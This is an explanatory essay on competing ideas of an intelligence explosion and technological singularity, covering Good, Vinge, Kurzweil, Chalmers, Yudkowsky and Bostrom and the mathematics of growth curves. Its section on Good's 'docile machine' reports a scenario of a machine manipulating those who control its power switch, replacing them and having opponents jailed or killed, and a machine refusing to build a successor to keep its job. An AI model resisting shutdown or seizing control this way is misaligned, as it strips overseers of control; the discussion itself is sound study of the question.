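# Competing concepts of an intelligence explosion and the technological singularity

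## What is meant by an intelligence explosion and a singularity

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines designing more capable successors. "Technological singularity" is a looser term for a future break in history caused by technology. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the first term in 1965. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the second in *Technological Singularity* (1993), and the futurist Ray Kurzweil later brought it to a general audience. The two terms cover several different ideas, one of which could come true while the others fail, though people often treat the terms as synonyms.

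This ambiguity causes the most trouble for predicted dates. Two people might both say that the singularity will come by 2045 but mean different events. One might follow Kurzweil, who, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports, expects that by that year people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The other might expect that by 2045 some laboratory will have built a machine that designs machines better than its engineers can, and that each generation will then build the next. Kurzweil's prediction could come true even if no machine ever designed another without human direction, and the other prediction could come true even if nobody merged with a machine.

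Claims that the singularity is already here, which became common in 2026, have the same problem. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors in a letter that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, but also called the term "fuzzy". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now in the singularity". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) explained this as a claim that the technology had reached the threshold of improving itself. Yet *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* (The Indian Express) reports that Altman sees an exponential curve with no single identifiable tipping point.

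In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of the executives had defined the word. He considered several possible meanings (growth beyond human control, merging with machines, a future people cannot predict, and Good's superior machine) and judged that the world had reached none of them. Three months later, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, did supply a definition in *Import AI 477*. He told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun, by which he meant that AI speeds up science and technology until people struggle to keep up.

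Contrary to Marcus, the University of Sydney (2026) stated that the term has a precise meaning, which it credited to Vinge. In this definition, machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and begins improving itself, too fast for people to predict or control. The definition is clear enough, but it is narrower than Vinge's own, because his essay also allows for superhuman minds that consist of a computer network and its users, or of people with improved brains.

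### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity, as 1/x does at x = 0. The best-known early use of the word for human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) for his friend, one of the founders of computing. Ulam mentions a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which he writes appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

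Ulam devotes only one sentence to the idea. He gives no date, does not mention intelligent machines, and does not make clear whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". Later writers, including Vinge, have mostly credited von Neumann with it, but Vinge adds that von Neumann appears to have been thinking of normal technical progress. Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thinks that without it the world would only get more technical riches than it could absorb.

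The oldest version describes an acceleration but gives no particular cause for it. Seven years later, Good proposed a cause, a machine that outdoes every person at intellectual work and therefore also at designing machines, and he called the result an explosion.

### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

A superintelligence is any system, single or collective, that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it excels only at chess. A superintelligence need not be a machine or be able to improve itself. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is a stricter concept, since it must be a machine and must far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Human-level AI, which can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people, is well below both. According to Shivam's *AI singularity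 explained*, writers usually treat general human-level ability as a milestone that could precede the singularity, not as the singularity itself.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's gains in ability help produce its next gains. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2001 distinguished getting better at a task from getting better at improving. An AI system that learns to translate Portuguese more accurately has become better at a task. If it finds a cheaper way to train AI systems, it has become better at improving, which gives the next system a better starting point.

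Recursive self-improvement can involve more than the lone program rewriting its own code that the phrase suggests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing centres can all be part of the loop, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Definitions vary widely in how much of the work machines must do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) criticizes some authors for counting any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost everything since the first tools. Favaro and Clark (2026) reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated the process. Axios, in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), described the full version as AI that repeatedly helps build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance.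 It reported in August 2026 that the industry had not reached that stage, and that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing.

Recursive self-improvement does not have to lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) studies the mathematics of a chain in which one AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. His definition of recursive self-improvement deliberately includes chains that only multiply the speed of progress by some factor and chains whose gains soon taper off.

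*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, because they do research work and do it faster, and the larger workforce then produces still better systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts this loop as an explosion once it is strong enough to sustain itself, so that progress accelerates even if nobody adds computing power or human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a much stricter definition, which requires capabilities to go to infinity in finite time. Strictly speaking, no real process could meet that requirement, whereas a loop that sped up for five years and then stalled could still count as an explosion under the weaker definition.

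*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* treats recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state. This scheme fits Good's idea well, but it excludes the views that the singularity will come from technical progress in general, as von Neumann perhaps expected, or from a merging of people and computers.

### Four questions for any account

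Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. They include accelerating change, the arrival of superintelligence, the failure of prediction, a crisis of excessive complexity, and the midpoint of a growth curve that is about to slow down. Many writers combine several of these meanings, and Sandberg notes that Vinge does so within a single essay. Four questions are enough to distinguish most of them.

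The acceleration might be in the ability of machines, the pace of science, the computing power that a dollar buys, the size of the economy or the number of people. One of these can speed up without the others. The signs that Kahn collects for 2026 include a 50 percent rise in new sign-ups at Stripe and OpenAI's release of 722 machine-written mathematical papers, but a boom in small firms is very weak evidence of how fast mathematics is advancing.

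The acceleration may come from machines designing better machines, or from each generation of tools helping people make the next, as tools have long done. The cause affects what could stop the process. A shortage of good research ideas would directly impede Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, but a trend across the whole economy would be less vulnerable because it has many more sources of growth.

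The intelligence could reside in one machine, in many machines, or in people and machines working together as a single system. Sandberg draws a related distinction between a local singularity, in which one entity or a small group pulls ahead, and a global one, in which the whole economy advances.

A predicted date for the singularity could mark the day somebody switches on a certain machine, the year a growth curve goes vertical, or the start of a period with no clear boundaries. Fortune (2026) contrasts Kurzweil, who describes the singularity as an unmistakable break, with Altman, who sees a transformation that begins while people remain in control and daily life seems normal. Altman's claim is hard to refute because each new AI ability can count as further evidence that the singularity has arrived. Shivam reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the moment to falling into a black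 hole, since it may be impossible to know from the inside when one has crossed over.

### Exponential, finite-time and S-shaped growth

Much of the argument about the singularity is about the shape of a growth curve, and "exponential" is the word people most often misuse in it. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. If a measure of ability starts at 1 and doubles every two years, it reaches 32 after ten years and 1,024 after twenty. The curve has no date at which it ends or abruptly changes course, and any year on it looks like any other except in scale.

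Under finite-time growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, the total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, and the curve has a mathematical singularity at the end of year four.

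S-shaped growth starts out like exponential growth and then levels off as it nears a ceiling. The table compares the three, all starting at 1, with a ceiling of 100 for the S-shaped curve.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Finite-time | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4 | no value | 3.9 |
| 10 | 32 | no value | 24 |
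| 20 | 1,024 | no value | 91 |

For the first two years, nobody with ordinary, slightly noisy measurements could tell these curves apart. The finite-time curve is slightly behind at first. The exponential and S-shaped curves stay close for much longer, and an observer might still confuse them at year ten.

One equation covers two of the three curves. Sandberg discusses models in which knowledge X grows at the rate gX<sup>φ</sup>, where g is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. When φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When φ is above 1, even slightly, X reaches infinity at a definite date. The finite-time column in the table uses φ = 2. With φ = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the last, so if the first takes two years, X reaches infinity after roughly thirty. When φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer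 than the last. For the S-shaped curve, X is multiplied by its remaining distance to the ceiling, so growth slows toward zero as X approaches the ceiling.

Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching a vertical asymptote. Suppose successive doublings take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5 years, and so on. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but the sum of their times has no limit, so infinitely many doublings never fit into a finite period. Evidence that doubling times are getting shorter is therefore not by itself evidence of a finite-time singularity.

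No real quantity can become infinite. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10<sup>43</sup> bits on the information that a system of one kilogram and one metre can hold. Even exponential growth in anything made of matter has to slow eventually, because the volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time. Ord adds that growth towards a vertical line requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. In the four-year example, the twenty-first doubling takes about a minute, and any designing, training and testing it needs would have to fit into that minute.

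If a growth model's curve reaches infinity at a finite date, the model must fail by that date. It may fail long before then, and the curve can't be used to predict what happens instead. Growth could level off in an S-curve, slow to an exponential rate, or collapse.

Some economists have concluded that such models are wrong. Sandberg describes a pair of papers that rule out both infinite knowledge in finite time and a start from zero at a finite date in the past, which leaves only φ = 1. He finds this too strict, and he seems to be right, because a model can describe the present decade well without holding for all time. He follows the physicist Didier Sornette in reading a finite-time singularity as the sign of an approaching change of regime. Similar caution applies to current work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports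 that a simulation with fully automated software research and modest automation elsewhere "generates a singularity within six years". The word "singularity" here refers to the behaviour of the model's equations, not to people merging with computers or to a future that cannot be predicted.

### The four accounts

Good argues that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could build a better one and leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge holds that the models people use to predict the future stop working once minds greater than ours drive events, however those minds came about. Kurzweil and several others fit a curve to the record of technology, population or economic output and extend it to predict a date for the singularity. These accounts correspond roughly to the three schools into which Yudkowsky divides the field,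 which the Alignment Forum summarises.

Proponents of the remaining account, which falls outside his division, expect the global brain as a whole to become superhuman. The global brain is the network of people, computers and sensors, regarded as one system with an intelligence of its own. According to Sandberg, one proponent is Francis Heylighen, who predicts a global superorganism within a relatively short time.

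## Good's argument from a machine that designs machines

I. J. Good spent much of the Second World War as a statistician at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, where he worked with Alan Turing and helped to build and run some of the earliest computers. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, suspects that this experience lay behind Good's later hope that machines could save the world again. Good's best-known statement of his argument takes up one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper that is mostly about memory, meaning and artificial neural networks. Laid out in steps, the paragraph comes to this:

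1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people need never invent anything again, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

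Good had held this view for some time. In a footnote to his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he cited his own 1951 book review as an earlier source for it. He had already used the word "explosion" in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), which he based on a lecture to IBM. In the 1959 version, the machine only has to be good enough to work on the design of a better one, so a machine that was an excellent engineer but hopeless at law and poetry could still start the process.

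Von Neumann came close to this idea in lectures in 1949, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes in his timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Von Neumann argued that automata (self-operating machines) below a critical size can only produce automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can produce more complex ones. He too called this process explosive, but his argument did not involve intelligence, which Good added.

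### What the argument leaves unstated

It is fairly safe to infer from Good's definition that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. People will have designed the first such machine, so a designer better than any of them should be able to improve on it, if any improvement is possible. An explosion requires this step to repeat, which depends on several more assumptions, but Good writes only that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

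Above all, Good's argument requires that the gains not shrink. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the next 110, then 115, then 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine in this series designs a better one, just as Good supposes, yet none reaches 120. If each machine were instead 10 percent better than its predecessor, the fiftieth would score above 10,000. Good gives no reason to expect steady percentage gains rather than shrinking ones. The philosopher David Chalmers later made this assumption an explicit premise.

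The generations must also follow each other quickly. Even steady gains of 10 percent would hardly amount to an explosion if each new machine took ten years to build. The building time depends partly on whether anything other than intelligence is scarce, since even a brilliant designer may have to wait for materials, factories and money. Good expected people to design the first ultraintelligent machine by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. If its successors need experiments as well, those experiments will limit how fast the explosion can go. Perhaps Good thought that a sufficiently clever machine could replace most experiments with theory, but he does not say so.

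An editor of the book that contains the 1962 essay raised a similar doubt in a note at the end of the essay. The editor suggested that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make much progress on them. Psychical research was a poor example to choose, but the point also applies to any problem that needs slow or rare observations.

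Good considers whether a machine might refuse to design a better one. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. His solution is to let the machine improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This would satisfy a machine that objected to being replaced but not to being changed, and the result would be one growing machine instead of a line of successors.

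### From a lizard to a baby Newton

The 1965 argument begins with an ultraintelligent machine that already exists. In 1962, Good described how people might build one. He wrote that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He attributed a lizard's inability to play draughts to the small size of its brain. A machine at the level of a human baby would cost many times as much as the lizard machine, and a "baby Newton" or better would cost a small percentage more. Its makers would then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

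By 1965, Good thought the hard part was building a machine as intelligent as an ape, a somewhat higher level than he had previously suggested. He thought a baby's early ability to become familiar with objects and sounds was more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development.

The evolutionary timetable is weak support for either version. In 1959, Good himself had called natural evolution extremely wasteful and blind, and a blind process can take a billion years to do something an engineer would find easy. His argument about the cost of the last step is stronger. Newton's brain was made of the same material as anyone else's, and presumably not much more of it, so the difference between an ordinary baby and a baby Newton cannot have required much extra hardware.

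Good used similar reasoning against B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that at double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent, and he took Bowden's remark as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. Good does not derive the factor of two, but it matters to his argument. If ultraintelligence cost a thousand times as much as ordinary intelligence, people might live with human-level machines for decades before anyone could afford an ultraintelligent one.

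In the 1962 essay, the baby Newton sets off an "explosive" development in science, by which Good meant one far faster than any before it in any science. This is a much weaker claim than growth to infinity at a definite date, and observers could check it. He expected medicine to advance greatly every month, while human scientists might have to take a lesser role. He also expected this success to cause overpopulation once disease had gone, and unemployment once the machines had designed efficient low-grade robots. The machines would have to offer useful political and economic suggestions to make up for the problems their existence created.

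Good at first expected an abrupt change. In 1959 he wrote that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a critical size, so people would have very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because this would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. Three years later he was less sure that useful machines had to be near the threshold, and he allowed that machines might be "merely fantastically useful". Such machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

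Machines would remain at that level if their intelligence had a ceiling, and Good gave one reason why it might. A brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, could be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are, but Good found other explanations more acceptable. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and people with larger heads might be top-heavy. A machine can fill a building, so the limit on head size would not apply to it. Good considered it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that there was no ceiling.

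Good wrote that if he lost the bet, the main hope of an explosion in the sciences and arts would come from specially bred men and women. He referred to R. A. McConnell, who had discussed breeding people of greater genius than any before them. Good thought the ceiling on machines might last only until these geniuses worked on the problem. He evidently saw machines as only one possible route to an explosion, and Vinge later allowed for superhuman people too.

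### One machine or several

Good expected "the first ultraintelligent machine" to be working with others before long. In 1962, he argued that it would be economical for machines to communicate so closely that they could act as a single machine, whereas human committees have to rely on speech, which is slow. The machines would suggest a better method themselves, presumably with some kind of hierarchy, so people would not need to work one out. If the links were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several.

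Good's 1965 argument has a weakness that he does not mention. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes any one person, but it takes an industry of many thousands of specialists to design a modern computer. A machine could be better than each of them without being better than all of them together. A group of linked machines that thought as one would have a much better chance of outdoing the whole industry.

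Good's superintelligence could therefore be collective, although only machines would belong to it. Good wrote in 1965 that, until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and computers in very close partnership, with the computer contributing speed and accuracy and the person imagination. He thought a chess player could already use a computer effectively in this way, and that by about 1980 the feats of such partnerships would encourage donors to pay for further development. Supporters of the global brain expect the partnership itself to become superhuman, whereas Good saw it as a temporary measure.

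Good wanted there eventually to be only one of these "oracles", controlled by the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to connect to each other, which he called a possible route to world government. He may have been half joking, but he gave no argument that the machines would choose to connect. Machines that served two hostile states would have as much reason to compete as the states did, unless they abandoned the aims their builders had given them.

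### Why Good wanted a theory of the brain

Much of the 1965 paper is about how the brain remembers and understands. Good believed people needed to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design an ultraintelligent machine. He expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, made of simple connected units modelled on nerve cells. He did not try to guess the principles behind later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

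His theory modifies one by the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that are active together, typically corresponds to one element of conscious thought. An assembly stays active for up to about half a second and reduces activity in the rest of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups with denser connections that can be active without dominating the cortex. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies remain active, typically for about ten seconds, and help determine which assembly comes next. On this theory, the meaning of a statement lies in the subassemblies that remain active after someone hears it.

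Good thought that a machine would need much less equipment if it stored meanings rather than sentences. If people can express every proposition in a hundred ways, a machine that linked sentences would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links for each association between two propositions, while a machine that stored meanings would need a single link. He admitted that the hundred was a pure guess. Good also doubted that designers would need a detailed theory of meaning, because a suitable network could learn meaning through reward and punishment, much as a child does.

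This is all a proposal for how people might build the first machine. The argument for an explosion doesn't depend on it, and would survive if the subassembly theory were wrong. Barrat thinks Good was more right about neural networks than he knew. Good was less prescient about the wiring. He suggested giving the artificial neurons microminiature radio transmitters.

### Dates and costs

Between 1959 and 1970, Good made four forecasts, though they were not all for the same event.

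| Year of the text | What Good was dating | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979, with a range of roughly 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | The baby Newton and the explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not within the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

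The dates in the 1959 row come from Good's estimate of 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5. He assumed that somebody would succeed within a hundred years. For 1970, the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* mentions only "a few decades" and divides computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. The more exact figure comes from Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project.

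Muehlhauser also quotes Good's 1962 cost estimate of 10<sup>8.7 ± 1.0</sup> dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good explained that his estimate was so high because the human cortex has some 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other cells. The central figure is about five cents a neuron. Good added that he might have overestimated, since future electronic components would operate about a million times as fast as a neuron.

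In 1965, Good put the cost of simulating a whole brain at $100 billion, allowing ten dollars for each artificial neuron. This was 200 times his central estimate of 1962, and he did not expect anyone to raise that much. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". Yet he thought its builders were unlikely to get more than about a thousandth of Keynes's estimated worth, or £100 million.

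Good did not calculate any of the dates from these costs or from a trend. He called 1978 a guess, "for what it is worth", and described the conclusions of the 1965 paper as primarily his own opinions. All four dates have passed without an ultraintelligent machine. This counts against Good as a forecaster but doesn't affect his argument, which is about what would happen once such a machine existed.

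### The docile machine

The 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good offers little support for this beyond saying that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and that machines might solve social problems, including those they had caused. He also admits that the human race might become redundant, and that the machine's enormous value could therefore be negative. His hopes depend on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Barrat points out that people who quote the famous paragraph often omit this condition.

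This condition is strange because the builders would have to learn from the machine how to control it. A machine docile enough to answer honestly would already be largely under control, and they could not trust any other machine's answer. Good returned to the idea in a 1982 passage that lukeprog quotes, suggesting that people might first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of designing an ethical one. In 1959, Good had put more weight on what people should do beforehand. He thought the explosion could lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

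In his 1970 paper, Good argued against relying on a power switch, in a passage that lukeprog quotes at length. The machine could recommend who should operate the switch, advise that they be well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. The early recommendations would look like ordinary good management, so people might not notice the danger until they had lost control of the switch. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. He proposed an association to consider the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

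Good was much gloomier by 1998, when he wrote a short account of his life for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. His former assistant gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes from it. Good recalled his sentence about the survival of man and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. The evidence for this change of mind is a single unpublished note, although the words are Good's own. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good gives up his confidence that people would benefit from machines that design better machines, but he does not retract his claims about the machines themselves.

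## Whether each smarter machine can build a still smarter one

In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) added the premise about continuing gains that Good had left out. He numbered the steps of the argument, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong.

He uses three levels of ability. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

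1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is compatible with a very slow explosion. Every line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

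To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The evolutionary argument is the weaker of the two. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolves only once in a billion galaxies, anyone discussing the question will live where it did. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 articles about his argument, Chalmers accepted that this raised enough doubt to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

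The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. It holds if they use an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since parents do not have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Simulating a brain has a similar drawback, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks much more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are products of machine learning, which is some support for this premise.

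### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's argument in a stricter form. Chalmers takes the first machine that is more intelligent than both its creator and every human, and measures how far it is ahead of its creator. He argues that each machine can create a successor at least that far ahead of itself, as in the earlier series with steady gains of 10 percent.

This step relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to be true of one kind of machine that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

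The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule out such a series, because each machine must beat its maker by a fixed minimum. This is correct, but a definition can't guarantee that the next machine can be built, so the argument relies entirely on the proportionality thesis to show that. Chalmers called this thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

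His own evidence for it is thin. He suggests that a 10 percent increase in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 percent. He also writes that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes two good objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so his success is a poor guide to the hundredth round of improvement. Second, intelligence is not the same as design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they did not invent the computer.

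A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks parodied the argument. A "superteacher" is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this conclusion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and that the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. Machines might escape the second problem, since their designers can change the hardware, but the first is the question of whether the proportionality thesis holds.

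The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. If successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800, each gain is 100 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 2, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, and the percentage gain shrinks each time. Chalmers accepts this and restricts his argument to scales that fit people's ordinary sense of what counts as much more intelligent. This restriction is reasonable for a philosophical argument, but it makes the thesis difficult to test.

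He also gives a version that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can write systems that program better still. That ability must also correlate with others that people care about, such as solving scientific problems. This version is easier to test, but its conclusion may be narrower, because programming ability could explode while the ability to make peace hardly changed.

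### Speed and intelligence

In an explosion of speed, unlike one of intelligence, machines would think faster without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers traces this idea to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that human-level machines design computer chips, and that they need two years of their own working time to double a chip's speed. Once they run on the new chips, the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The total is four years, as in the finite-time example above.

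An intelligence explosion could happen without a speed explosion, and vice versa. For example, machines could become steadily more intelligent at a constant speed, with each generation taking a decade. Chalmers thinks the two would work well together, and that a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion even if the gains in intelligence soon shrank. As an extreme case, he later imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years.

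Thought could physically run much faster than it does in human brains. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second and that their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He estimates that a mind could run a million times faster than a human one without exotic hardware, finishing a year of thinking in 31 seconds. But a one-hour laboratory experiment would feel to that mind like more than a century, so faster thought would help most with work that needs few experiments.

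### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky replaces the proportionality thesis with a question from economics. An AI system can invest its mental work in faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms, which increase the amount of mental work it can invest. He asks how large the return on this reinvestment is, and illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942.

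In a reactor, a neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that each one leads to is called k. If k is 0.9, a single neutron leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, then 0.73, and the whole chain adds up to 10. If k is above 1, the chain grows until something stops it. Fermi had the control rod drawn out in stages. At each stage the neutron level rose and then settled, until k reached 1.0006 and the level began to double every two minutes. His team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, or about fourteen doublings.

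The doublings took as long as two minutes because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons appear only after a delay, and the chain reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An argument for a rapid explosion needs to estimate both the return and the cycle time, because the same return can produce a slow rise or an explosion depending on how long each cycle takes.

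Yudkowsky, who says that he does not mean the reactor as an argument by analogy, describes three cases:

- **k below 1.** Each improvement makes the next so much harder that the process fizzles out. A million copies of von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one.
- **k slightly above 1.** Machines gradually take over more of the world's mental work, and the economy grows faster. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the economy would double every month to year.
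- **k well above 1, with short cycles.** An AI system rewrites its software or gets hold of more computers, and becomes much more capable before it needs any new chip factories.

Yudkowsky favours the third case. One of his reasons is that people have invented everything from farming to computers with much the same brain. They could not use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could. He also argues from the fossil record that better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He admits that this is a great oversimplification. The fossil evidence also concerns natural selection, which did not itself improve between steps, and it covers only the range up to the human brain.

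He says his other evidence is mixed. A fixed chess program's rating rises only at a steady rate as its computing power grows exponentially. Scientists publish exponentially more papers, but he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes that no single law covers all of these cases, and that researchers should model the causes behind each curve instead of extending whichever curve they prefer.

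### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed that the rate at which intelligence increases equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort one more unit of intelligence takes. The equation is nearly true by definition, but it separates the designers' effort from the difficulty of the problem, which Good had conflated.

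If the machine does its own design work, the effort grows with its intelligence. The outcome then depends on the recalcitrance:

| Effort | Recalcitrance | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Linear |
| Proportional to intelligence | Rises with the square of intelligence | Slower and slower |
| Proportional to intelligence | Rises in proportion to intelligence | Linear |
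| Proportional to intelligence | Constant | Exponential |
| Proportional to intelligence | Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | Finite-time |

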